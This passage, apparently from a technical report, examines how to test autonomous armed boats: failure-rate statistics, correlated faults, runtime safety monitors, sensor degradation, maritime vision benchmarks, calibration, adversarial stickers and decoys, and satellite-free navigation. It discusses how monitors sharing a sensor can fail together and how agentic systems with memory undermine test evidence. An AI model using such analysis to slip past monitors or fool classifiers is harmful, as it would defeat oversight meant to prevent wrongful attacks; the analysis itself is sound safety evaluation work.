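Suppose a boat attacks the wrong vessel once in 10,000 encounters on the open ocean and once in 100 in a hazy strait. If 99 percent of its trials take place on the ocean and the rest in the strait, its overall error rate is about 1 in 5,000. If it then spends half its encounters in the strait, the rate rises to about 1 in 200, which is 25 times worse with the same software. Conditions missing from the trials are a harder problem, because the testers have no failure rate for them to put in the formula.

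Old training data can produce the same problem. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) warned that a defence system's training data could be faulty or out of date. They traced how bad data might lead a ship's self-defence system to attack something that wasn't hostile.

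Software updates also make reliability harder to prove. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) reports that the US Navy has shown it can update combat software during a deployment. An update can fix faults, but strictly speaking the 2,995 clean trials were run on the previous version. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the damage a bad fix might do has no upper limit, and that only a long run without failures can show that a fix introduced no new fault. With ordinary code, an engineer could reasonably argue that the old trials still count because most of the program hasn't changed. But retraining a neural network can change its response to almost any image, so it is hard to say which of the old trials still count.

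If one image in 1,000 fools the classifier, ordinary traffic will fool it about once in 1,000 encounters, but an enemy who discovers that image can put it on every decoy. Random trials are little help in estimating how long this discovery would take, and a better test is to pay a capable team to look for the image. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, made a similar point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said that "the adversary always gets a vote" in battle, and worried that systems would fail there because haste to keep up with China had cut testing short.

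Finally, boats in a fleet usually run the same software, so an admiral would also care whether they could all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 boats each have a 1 percent chance per day of mistaking a ferry for a warship. If their errors are independent, about one boat errs on an average day, and the chance that ten or more err on the same day is less than one in a million. If a certain kind of haze triggers a flaw they all share, the average is the same, but all 100 boats err together on about one day in 100 and none err on the other days.

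Shared flaws also weaken the test record. If 100 identical boats each go through 30 scenarios, the 3,000 results are not independent. A standard correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of boats that share each scenario and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 results count as about 59 independent trials. A record with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 5 percent, whereas a navy that treated the results as independent would think it had ruled out anything above 0.1 percent.

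### Two warnings from 1993

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and nuclear plants long before armed drones existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. Running a single copy until it failed would take about ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

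Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't make the method workable. Butler and Finelli looked at one experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six rounds of debugging. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, its testers had run it for about 22 times its estimated mean time between failures. After 130 failures, that ratio had risen to 70. This happens because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are rarer and each adds less to the failure rate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years.

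Having several teams write the same program and taking the majority result can be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, at least two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the next is more likely to fail too. A half-hidden hull in fog, for example, is probably hard for every classifier.

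Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a system has run without failure for some period, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running without failure for the same period again. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failure, and very little confidence about the next million.

These results don't rule out testing an armed boat. A requirement of 1 wrongful engagement in 1,000 encounters is far looser than anything in civil aviation, and a navy can run 2,995 trials even though it can't test for a million years. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because the sophistication that protects a crew from the enemy also makes the system harder to keep safe.

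But a loose requirement allows more wrongful engagements as the fleet grows. At 100,000 encounters a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 wrongful engagements a year. To reduce that to one, the navy would need a rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 300,000 trials without a wrongful engagement to show it.

### Ways to need fewer live trials

The most popular reply is to test in simulation. A computer can run 89,850 encounters without sending a ship to sea, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the method used to judge whether each result was right. More runs reduce random error, but they don't correct errors in the simulator, such as fog that is too thin.

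Zhao and colleagues use an invented example to show how testers might check whether a simulator's results match those from the road. A self-driving car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The testers want 95 percent confidence that the two estimates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but they reach only 83 percent. Doubling the simulated runs raises their confidence to 91 percent. The simulator passes only after the testers improve it.

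This procedure is sensible, but it works much less well for rare events. Two percentage points is twenty times the failure rate that the navy wants to prove. A boat that fails once in 1,000 encounters will probably complete 500 real trials without failing, and its record would then match a simulator that never produces failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that trust in a simulator must also come from evidence about its physics and how it was built.

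Testers can also concentrate on difficult scenarios. Zhao and colleagues find that this works better than random testing when failures cluster in a rare kind of encounter, but worse when failures occur in a common kind and testers spread their effort evenly over many kinds. Difficult scenarios help testers find faults, but to estimate a failure rate, testers still need to know how often those scenarios will occur on patrol.

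Prior evidence can also reduce the number of trials needed. If a navy can reasonably count the record of similar boats as 2,000 clean trials, it needs only 995 more. But the 2,000 is difficult to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has worked on every previous product. With no other information, the expected chance that it works on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past successes, so eight successes give 90 percent. A more cautious approach, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only the prior beliefs that analysts can support with evidence and takes the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

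A mathematical proof covers every input at once, so it could replace statistical evidence for some parts of a weapon. Engineers could prove that the firing circuit stays open whenever the computed position is outside the permitted area or the clock has passed a deadline. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are tractable only if engineers design the system for them from the start. A proof is also about a model of the boat, so it would still hold if someone spoofed the boat's position, and the weapon could then fire outside the permitted area. Nobody can prove that the classifier recognises frigates, because nobody has a formal definition of what a frigate looks like in pixels.

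Narrow operating limits are probably the most useful response, because they improve all three earlier calculations. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit about the conditions it covers. If a navy allows its boat to attack in only three of the 30 combinations, it needs 8,985 clean trials instead of 89,850. If it restricts attacks to waters that civilians have left, a far larger share of alarms will be correct. If approvals lapse after ten minutes, the boat has little time to lose its target among other ships.

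The navy misses opportunities as a result. The boat must also be able to detect when it has left its limits, which is easy for a time limit but hard for a limit on haze.

A runtime monitor is meant to enforce such limits while the boat is operating. It is a separate, preferably simple program that checks the main software and can block a shot. Suppose the classifier approves a wrong target in 1 of 100 encounters, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those mistakes. If the two fail independently, a wrong target gets past both in 1 of 10,000 encounters. If both use the same camera in the same fog, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. To show a rate of 1 in 10,000 without assuming independence, testers need about 30,000 trials of the combined system without a failure.

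Still, a monitor that can only block shots can't cause additional wrongful engagements, so leaving it out seems hard to justify on safety grounds. It will help more if it relies on different physics, such as using radar to measure hull length as a check on a camera. Littlewood and Strigini recommended keeping safety monitors as independent as possible from the main controls. They also described British nuclear guidelines that never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for a boat might be a mechanical lock that only a person can remove.

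### Testing military AI in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, the Pentagon issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Two months later, it issued a guidebook, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* (2025), which describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" and comprehensive testing as a challenge for many AI systems. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also calls for more rigorous methods.

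The Pentagon may have fewer people to carry out this guidance. Douglas Schmidt approved the December 2024 manual as the Pentagon's director of operational testing. In September 2025, he and Nickolas Guertin wrote that many of the office's most experienced civilian testers and contractors were being pushed out. If they are right, the department is losing independent testers while speeding up purchases of weapons that are harder to test.

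The most detailed recent work covers agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal through many steps, choosing tools and keeping a memory as they go. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and concludes that agentic AI weakens all eight.

Reliability testing assumes that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. But each step an agent takes becomes the input to the next, so a small early difference can lead to a completely different plan, and two staffs who give the same system the same problem may get different answers. Testing also assumes that a result stays valid until someone changes the software, but an agent with a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates it.

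They also describe a system that maintains a picture of ships at sea and decides for itself which sensors and platforms to query. If testers add jamming, the system may query different sources, which changes the information it receives. If it then makes a mistake, the testers can't easily tell whether the jamming or the different information caused it.

The paper doesn't cover narrow rule-based systems or ordinary machine learning, so its criticisms apply more to a boat that uses a language model to plan its mission than to one with a plain ship classifier. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from published methods and from how agents work, without running experiments, and they accept that classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

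Richard and colleagues argue that testers can't support a broad claim that such a system is reliable, but with mature methods could support narrower ones, for instance that it stays within a defined mission, obeys constraints that software enforces at runtime, and varies from run to run by a measured amount. Some of the evidence can only come from watching the system in service, so they want test evidence to have expiry conditions, with a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. That is awkward for a boat with no link, because nobody ashore can read its record of its own behaviour until contact returns. The boat would have to carry the expiry conditions and stop itself when they are met.

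## Laboratory tests of target recognition with degraded sensors

Some measured losses from bad visibility are far worse than the one assumed in the previous section's haze example, where a ship classifier's detection rate fell from 95 to 80 percent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a program that finds small drones in pictures. The program's score fell from 0.956 out of 1 in clear air to 0.048 in the heaviest artificial fog.

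Laboratory tests like this are cheap, and they let researchers run the software on the same object in clear air, fog and darkness, which no navy can arrange at sea. But most public maritime tests come from work on collision avoidance, which doesn't require establishing whose ship has been detected.

### What each sensor contributes

| Sensor | What it adds | What it lacks | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|---|
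| Visible-light camera | Colour, markings, hull shape | A direct measure of distance | Fog, glare, darkness, rain, spray on the lens |
| Thermal camera | Shapes by their heat, day or night | Markings and fine texture | Heavy rain, hot backgrounds |
| Navigation radar | Range and bearing over long distances, in any light | Hull shape | Wave clutter, rain, jamming |
| Lidar (ranging by laser) | Three-dimensional shape, to within centimetres | Long range | Fog, rain, snow, strong light |
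| Sonar | Echoes through dark or murky water | Colour and surface detail | Background noise, stray echoes |
| AIS broadcasts | A ship's name, position and course | Proof that any of it is true | Radio interference, silence, false reports |

Liu and colleagues list typical resolutions, which show how little detail some sensors capture of a distant ship. Navigation radar has a bearing resolution of about one degree, which spans about 175 metres at 10 kilometres, so a frigate and a small cargo ship can each appear as a single blob. A common thermal camera produces an image 640 pixels wide. With a 30-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 4 metres at 5 kilometres, so a 20-metre patrol boat is about five pixels long.

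Fog and jamming mostly affect different sensors. Jamming can stop radar from detecting targets and block AIS signals, but it doesn't affect cameras. Fog ruins camera images, but radar that uses longer wavelengths works through it with little loss. This is the main reason for carrying several kinds of sensor. However, radar and lidar emit energy that an enemy can detect, so a boat trying to stay hidden may have to switch them off and depend on its cameras.

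Combining data from several sensors is called fusion. Software can merge the raw measurements before interpreting them, which keeps the most information but requires the sensors to be aligned exactly. It can instead interpret each sensor's data separately and compare the conclusions, which works better when a sensor is lost but discards weak clues that might have been meaningful in combination. Many recent designs merge the data partway through interpretation, after a network has turned each sensor's data into a more abstract summary.

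Sensors are harder to align on a boat than on a car. Liu and colleagues warn that pitching and long-term vibration shift them relative to each other. A one-degree error moves a radar contact 87 metres sideways at 5 kilometres, which in a crowded strait may put it on the wrong ship.

Software that matches AIS broadcasts to ships in an image will label each ship with whatever identity its crew chose to send. A camera can expose an obvious mismatch, such as a speedboat broadcasting a tanker's identity, but it can't expose an armed trawler broadcasting as a trawler. A missing broadcast doesn't prove hostility either, since many small boats don't carry AIS equipment.

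### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples with a scoring rule. The usual scores for detection are recall, the share of real objects that the software finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. A report counts as correct only if the box it draws overlaps the true one sufficiently, where

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

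Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into a score from 0 to 1. For the drone detector's AP score, any overlap above one half counted as a correct detection.

What these scores mean depends on the labels. Liu and colleagues list 19 public maritime datasets, and the tasks they set are to find, outline or track objects, or to mark the water's edge. Four datasets from that list, together with a thermal one from a recent competition, show the range:

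| Dataset | What the labels distinguish | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| WUTDet | Ships | The software finds ships |
| Maritime Collision Avoidance Dataset | Vessels and navigational objects | It finds both in thermal pictures |
| MULTIAQUA | Fixed obstacles, moving obstacles, water, sky | It can tell where a boat may safely go |
| LaRS | Eight kinds of movable object, including boats, buoys and swimmers | It can tell a boat from a swimmer |
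| MVDD13 | Thirteen types of ship | It can tell ship types apart |

Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) present the largest of these collections of ship images in *WUTDet*. They labelled 381,378 ships in 100,576 images, all simply as "ship". They explain that a ship's type matters little for avoiding a collision, and that many of the ships are too small in the image for anyone to label their type reliably. More than a third of the ships cover an area no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

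Datasets that label ships by type use easier images. In MVDD13, 95 percent of the ships are larger than 96 by 96 pixels, compared with 22 percent in WUTDet. A good score on MVDD13 is therefore weak evidence that a system can identify a ship near the horizon. Liang and colleagues also describe McShips, which covers 13 military and civilian types, but the full dataset is not publicly available and the reduced version has only two categories.

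Even perfect type recognition would not establish that a ship is hostile. Greece and Turkey both operate frigates built to the German MEKO 200 design, so a network that correctly classified a ship as a MEKO 200 would not have identified its navy. A merchant ship can become a lawful target through its conduct, but no label in these datasets records that conduct, so the scores do not measure whether the software can recognise such a ship.

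### Scores in clear and degraded conditions

The most recent large comparison is a set of competitions held between December 2025 and March 2026. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

One competition used thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters, with 381 held back for the test. The winning entry had an average precision of 0.487, or 0.827 if any overlap above one half counted as a correct detection. The organisers' simple detector scored 0.314 and 0.631. But the winning entry combined six networks and needed two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor. A boat making 20 knots travels more than a kilometre in that time. The winning entry was also trained on the test images, without their labels, and a navy can't train on images from a battle that hasn't happened yet.

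The third-place team also gained 0.027 AP by correcting inconsistent labels on wind turbines, more than the 0.018 AP that separated it from first place. Small differences between detectors on a benchmark like this are probably a poor guide to which one would do better at sea.

Another competition required the software to run at 30 pictures a second on a small onboard computer. The best entry found 70 percent of the obstacles, and 63 percent of its reports were correct. It scored slightly below the previous year's winner. These figures are a better guide than the thermal results to the performance of software that a small USV could run, although the task was only to separate obstacles from water and sky.

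Accuracy fell most sharply at night. Teams received matched colour, thermal and lidar data from the MULTIAQUA dataset and had to mark which pixels belonged to moving obstacles such as boats and swimmers. The winner's markings overlapped the true ones by 79 percent during the day and 35 percent at night. The second-placed team's overlap fell from 70 to 7 percent and the third's from 61 to 14, even though all three teams had thermal and lidar data, which darkness barely affects.

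Averaging over all four labels hides much of this. The winner's average fell only from 93 to 71 percent, because water, sky and riverbank are large and fairly easy to mark. The night pictures all come from a single recording on a Slovenian river, with 200 labelled frames, so the test found a weakness but did not measure how common it would be on the open sea.

Some conditions also degrade detection much more than others. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures. Simulated rain reduced their recall by at most 11 percent, but simulated low light reduced it to zero. The fog study of drone detection cites earlier tests of the same type of detector, in which torrential rain halved the score, heavy motion blur cut it by 77 percent, and dense fog cut it by 95 percent.

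In that study, training on artificial fog raised the score in moderate fog from 0.229 to 0.829. The study also cites a different system that stayed fairly stable through similar fog on busier scenes, and suggests that fog hampers drone detection more because drones appear against plain backgrounds with little contrast to lose. A distant grey hull on a grey sea also has little contrast.

Nearly all of these weather effects are artificial. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that four detectors lost accuracy steadily as artificial damage to everyday photographs increased. If accuracy fell as steadily at sea, a monitor that measured image quality could block firing before the classifier became useless. Real fog is patchier, though, and Liu and colleagues report that most public maritime datasets come from clear weather and rarely grade visibility.

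### Picking out one object among many

A boat that has lost its communications link may need to find the particular ship its operator approved as a target. Two recent tests are closer to this task than ordinary detection tests are.

In the competition that Kiefer and colleagues describe, software had to match buoys in a camera picture to buoys on a chart. The winning entry had a precision of 92 percent and a recall of 69 percent, compared with 31 and 29 percent for the organisers' own system. The best entries used the boat's position and tilt to calculate where each buoy should appear in the picture. Matching AIS reports to ships is a similar task, but ships move and may send false reports.

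In *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Lin and Kim (2026) gave a boat in a simulated port a written description, such as "the yellow buoy near the dock", and had it approach that object. One network proposed objects that fitted the words, a filter removed likely distractions such as reflections and piers, and another network checked the remaining candidates against the description. The boat succeeded in 90 to 97 percent of runs, depending on the task, and headed for the wrong object in fewer than 3 percent. Without the filter, success on one task dropped to 40 percent.

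A wrong-target rate just under 3 percent would still be almost thirty times the illustrative standard of 1 in 1,000. Lin and Kim also point out that a boat that picks the wrong object can still steer towards it smoothly and without a collision. Better steering doesn't correct the choice of target, and an operator who received only a report of a successful approach would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

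### Training for the loss of a sensor

Muhovič and Perš (2025) argue in *MULTIAQUA* that thermal and lidar data helped so little at night because networks trained in daylight learn to depend on the colour picture, which is usually enough. The other sensors contribute little during training, so the network never learns to work from them alone.

Their remedy is to run each training example through the network twice, once with all the sensors and once with the colour picture blanked out. In simplified form, training then reduces

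total error = error with all sensors + error with the colour picture blank

They also add temporary outputs that must label the scene from the colour picture alone or from the other sensors alone, so each part learns to work without the rest. All the training pictures were taken in daytime, so researchers do not need to gather and label large amounts of night data.

The method prepares the network for a camera that has plainly stopped working. It is less clear whether the method prepares the network for glare that hides one side of the picture, or for a false AIS message, since both leave the network with data that looks usable. Designers can simulate such failures too, but only the ones they have thought of.

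Alam (2026), in *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions*, tested the same idea with an underwater camera and sonar, using data from a robot in a 7 by 6 by 5 metre test pool. Alam kept five kinds of object from the data and made four progressively worse versions of each camera picture, with less light, distorted colour, murkier water and more blur, but left the sonar data unchanged.

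One network, already trained on a huge collection of ordinary images, summarised the camera picture, and another summarised the sonar. Alam then compared several ways of using the two summaries. The simplest joined them end to end. A more flexible version calculated a weight g for each example:

combined summary = g × camera summary + (1 − g) × sonar summary

Alam trained one copy of this weighted version on clean pictures only, and another on all five levels of quality. The table gives the share of each kind of object that the system named correctly, averaged across the kinds. Guessing would score 20 percent, and sonar alone scored 36 percent throughout.

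| Picture quality | Camera only | Summaries joined | Weighted, trained on clean pictures | Weighted, trained on all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62% | 65% | 62% | 63% |
| Moderate damage | 61% | 62% | 70% | 67% |
| Severe damage | 50% | 52% | 50% | 64% |
| Extreme damage | 46% | 43% | 38% | 62% |

On the worst pictures, adding sonar made two of the three systems less accurate than the camera alone. Only the version trained on bad pictures avoided this loss. Its average weight on sonar rose from 14 percent for clean pictures to 41 percent for the worst ones, although it had no label showing how bad each picture was. When Alam applied the four kinds of damage separately, sonar helped most against murk and blur, and did not help against severe colour loss.

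At the worst level, the combined system's relative gain over the camera alone was 33.5 percent, but this rests on very few cases. Alam reports eight objects that only the combined system got right. The comparison also lacks a camera-only system trained on the damaged pictures, so some of the benefit may come from that training and not from the sonar.

Alam acknowledges other limits. The damage was artificial and affected only the camera, whereas real water can degrade both sensors. The sonar summary covered the whole scene, so the system may have used clues from the surroundings instead of the object itself. Alam also supplied the correct box around every object. This matters a great deal because, in a separate test, an ordinary detector that had to find the objects itself found 51 percent of them in clean pictures and 2 percent in the worst. The 62 percent in the table therefore applies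 only once the objects have been located, which is the harder problem.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar ships

Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each answer, and a designer might let a boat fire only when the score is above 95 percent. This rule makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time.

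They often aren't. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern image classifiers tended to be overconfident, and that a simple correction worked well. A network produces a raw number for each type before converting the numbers into percentages. The correction divides all of them by a constant T, chosen on a separate set of labelled pictures. If a hull scores 4 for "frigate" and 1 for "ferry", and those are the only choices, the uncorrected confidence in "frigate" is

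e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 95%

With T = 2, the classifier's confidence drops to 82 percent. The correction brings confidence closer to actual accuracy, but the classifier makes the same errors because the ranking of the classes stays the same.

The right T for clear pictures may be wrong in fog. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several methods on increasingly corrupted data and found that good calibration on clean data did not guarantee good calibration on corrupted data. Calibration also depends on the share of ships that are hostile. If a score of 95 percent is accurate in a test where half the ships are hostile, the same evidence implies only about a 2 percent chance that a ship is hostile in a strait where 1 in 1,000 is, as in the earlier rare-target calculation.

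Unfamiliar ships cause a related failure. A standard classifier divides all its probability among the types it was trained on, so it must label a new type of vessel as one of them, sometimes with high confidence. Designers can add an "other" category, as LaRS does. They can also have the system reject any image whose internal representation is far from those of the training images, or any answer with a low confidence score.

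All of these methods depend on an unfamiliar vessel looking different from the ones the system knows. A new type of research ship may resemble a known warship closely enough to be mistaken for one. A familiar ferry in fog may look different enough to be rejected, so a strict threshold makes the boat hold fire more often in bad weather, which is safe but gives an enemy an advantage. Rejection also doesn't help when a familiar fishing boat is carrying missiles.

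Muhovič and Perš avoid the problem by using broad labels, classing anything that floats and isn't fixed in place as a moving obstacle. This works for steering, since a boat should go around an object whatever it is. Broad labels aren't enough for a weapon, which has to identify the object before it fires.

### Decoys and adversarial patterns

A decoy imitates the feature that a sensor measures. A metal reflector on a small raft can return a radar echo as strong as a ship's, and a heat source can appear as a target on a thermal camera. Combining data from several sensors makes deception harder, because a decoy with a ship's radar echo may look nothing like a ship on camera. But in fog the boat may have only radar, and then the reflector alone can deceive it.

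An adversarial pattern is a design, often meaningless to a person, that an attacker has calculated to exploit the network itself and push it towards a wrong classification. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A person would still have recognised the sign, but the classifier misread it in every picture of their laboratory test and in 85 percent of the video frames they took from a moving car.

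That result shows that such attacks can work despite changes of angle and distance, which many people had doubted. It doesn't give a success rate against a naval weapon, because the attackers could examine the network and the sign was close and flat. An enemy at sea would have to fool a secret network, through haze, with a pattern painted on a rolling hull. However, an enemy who captured one boat could study its software.

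Defenders can train the system on known patterns and compare the camera's result with radar or thermal data. Training protects poorly against new kinds of patterns. Comparing sensors works better if they are independent, but Alam's experiment showed that a fused network may rely heavily on one of them even if nobody intended it to.

### Soldiers against Maven

The best-known comparison between people and a fielded military system concerns targets on land. Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images. In early 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

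These figures describe software from 2024 or earlier, and image recognition has improved since. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell whether Maven is still at 60 percent, has narrowed the gap with the soldiers, or now outperforms them.

Bloomberg's old figures also omitted the number of images and the false-positive rate, and a system that finds 60 percent of tanks could raise few false alarms or mistake every lorry for a tank. The figures do fit the public benchmarks in one respect, since an ordinary change in the weather reduced accuracy by far more than the gap between soldier and machine in normal conditions.

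### What public data cannot show

Navies have better sensors than researchers who publish their results. Some military radars can form a rough image of a ship, and receivers can recognise a warship by its radar signals. Libraries of engine and propeller noise help sonar operators do the same underwater. A classified system that combined all of these might identify warships much more reliably than any camera in the public tests, especially in open water. It might also fail when the enemy switches off its radars or copies someone else's signals, and the published scores aren't enough to judge either possibility.

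Public tests also lack a real opponent who studies the classifier and looks for ways to fool it. The degradation in these experiments comes from natural conditions such as fog, or from artificial damage that follows a formula the researchers chose. Few navies would publish the results of test attacks on their own systems, because an enemy could learn from them which attacks work.

More fundamentally, the scoring rules ignore the harm an error causes. Suppose two classifiers each examine 1,000 ships and make ten mistakes. One overlooks ten warships, and the other labels ten ferries as warships. Both are 99 percent accurate, but on an armed boat that has lost communications, the second classifier's errors could kill hundreds of passengers.

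## Simulations and field experiments on navigation and coordination without a link

A boat that may fire only inside a certain area must be able to determine its position, which even a perfect ship classifier can't provide. It must also avoid other traffic and, if it belongs to a group, avoid duplicating or obstructing the others' work. Researchers have tested these abilities with satellites or radio cut off, mostly in simulation and sometimes with small craft on sheltered water.

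### Keeping a position without satellites

Satellite interference already affects merchant ships in war zones, so an armed boat needs another way to keep its position. The usual fallback is an inertial navigation system. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds the changes up to get a velocity, then adds the velocities up to get a position. It therefore adds up any constant error twice. If an accelerometer reads too high by b, the position error after time t is

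error = ½ × b × t²

An accelerometer bias of one ten-thousandth of gravity (about 0.00098 metres per second squared) puts the boat's estimated position off by about 177 metres after 10 minutes, or closer to 170 metres if the calculation allows for the curvature of the Earth.

The formula works only for the first several minutes. Because the Earth is round, an inertial system with the wrong position also slightly miscalculates which way is down, and this counteracts the position error. The error from a constant accelerometer bias therefore oscillates with a period of about 84 minutes instead of continuing to grow. Gyroscope drift, however, causes a position error that keeps growing. A drift of a hundredth of a degree an hour adds roughly 0.6 nautical miles of error an hour, because a sixtieth of a degree is one nautical mile on the Earth's surface.

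To stop the drift, the boat has to measure something outside itself.

| Aid | What it contributes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed log | Measures speed directly, so the computer adds up errors once instead of twice | Some logs measure speed through the water and miss the current |
| Radar or camera landmarks | Match coastlines, towers or buoys to a chart | Open ocean has no landmarks; fog blinds cameras; radar reveals the boat |
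| Depth | Matches soundings to a map of the seabed | Flat or unmapped seabed; sonar pulses reveal the boat |
| Stars | Give latitude and longitude from measured angles and an accurate clock | Cloud, daylight, a pitching deck |

An unmeasured current of one knot carries a boat a nautical mile off course every hour, so designers combine several navigation aids. In *Design and Experimental Validation of an Autonomous USV for Sensor Fusion-Based Navigation*, Cohen-Salmon and Klein (2025) describe a USV they built to test such combinations. It carries two kinds of speed log alongside its inertial sensors.

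Gravity is a newer navigation aid. Its strength varies slightly from place to place, and satellites have mapped the variations at sea. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (Everitt, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial aboard a 29-metre ship near the Great Barrier Reef, using a sensor that measures gravity by tracking falling atoms. (GNSS is the general name for GPS and similar satellite systems.) Software matched the readings to the map to correct the position given by the inertial system. Over six hours and 83 kilometres, the error of the inertial system alone grew to about 26 kilometres, and its computed track showed the ship running aground. With gravity corrections, the error stayed at around one nautical mile for the first 70 kilometres and ended at about 4 kilometres.

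This result is encouraging because nobody can jam gravity and the sensor emits nothing for an enemy to detect. But it comes from one stretch of one route, and the team works for Q-CTRL, which makes the sensor. The map also shows little detail finer than about 11 kilometres. Everitt and colleagues cite comparisons in which errors caused by nearby land extended 17 kilometres offshore, which would include many of the straits where an armed boat most needs an accurate position.

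A navy could allow for position error by shrinking the area in which the boat may fire. If the area is a square 20 kilometres on each side and the boat's position may be wrong by 4 kilometres in any direction, the boat has to stay 4 kilometres inside every edge by its own reckoning. That leaves a 12-kilometre square, or 36 percent of the original area, and an error of 10 kilometres would leave nothing. The navy has to set the margin in advance from tests, because a boat with no outside fix can't measure its own error.

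### A drone as a lighthouse

Near a coast, a second vehicle can do much better. *AUSLUN* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an aerial drone that hovers low over the shore and guides a USV towards a distant vessel. The drone holds its position by watching features on the shoreline. It measures the direction to each vessel with a zoom camera, the distance to the target with a laser, and the distance to the USV through their radio link.

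The system is configured for a bearing error of about 0.7 degrees, which shifts the estimated position by 12 metres at a distance of one kilometre and 50 metres at four. Yang and colleagues reduce the error with a predict-and-correct tracking filter. Over one stretch of water off Abu Dhabi, the filter's average error against GPS was 11.4 metres, and it was within 16 metres 95 percent of the time. Converting each measurement directly into a position gave an average error of 27.5 metres.

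They also report one complete mission, in which the drone found the target and guided the USV from about 1,390 metres away to about 210, by the drone's own estimates. During the approach, they deliberately let the drone lose sight of the USV, and the drone searched around the last known direction until it found the USV again. They acknowledge that the target was stationary and that a single run shows the method is feasible but doesn't establish a success rate.

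The main weakness under jamming is that the drone guides the boat by radio. An enemy can jam this datalink as well as the satellite signal it replaces.

*Drone Carrier* (2025) describes an earlier test in the same waters with the craft on which that USV was based. The team removed every GPS antenna and had the system find one target among seven other vessels in an area of 3 square kilometres. Removing the antennas is a good way to keep satellite data from affecting the result, but it imitates only jamming, not spoofing.

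### Rules written for sailors

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea cover the common encounters between two power-driven vessels. If they meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). If they cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other "stands on", meaning it keeps its course and speed. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it is passing.

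The geometry is easy to program. If r is the other vessel's position relative to the boat and v is its relative velocity, they will be closest after a time

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance between them will then be |r + v·t|. Suppose a ship is 3 kilometres ahead and 3 kilometres to starboard, crossing to port at 10 metres per second, while the boat moves ahead at the same speed. The formula gives a distance of zero after five minutes, so they are on course to collide, and the boat has to give way.

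The harder parts of the regulations depend on judgement. They require action in "ample time", a "safe speed" and "good seamanship", without giving numbers. The stand-on vessel must hold its course, but it may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other isn't taking appropriate action, and it must do so once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. Crews may also have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. The rules mostly describe pairs of vessels, so they can conflict when a boat meets two ships at once. It may have to give way to a ship approaching from starboard while holding its course for another approaching from port.

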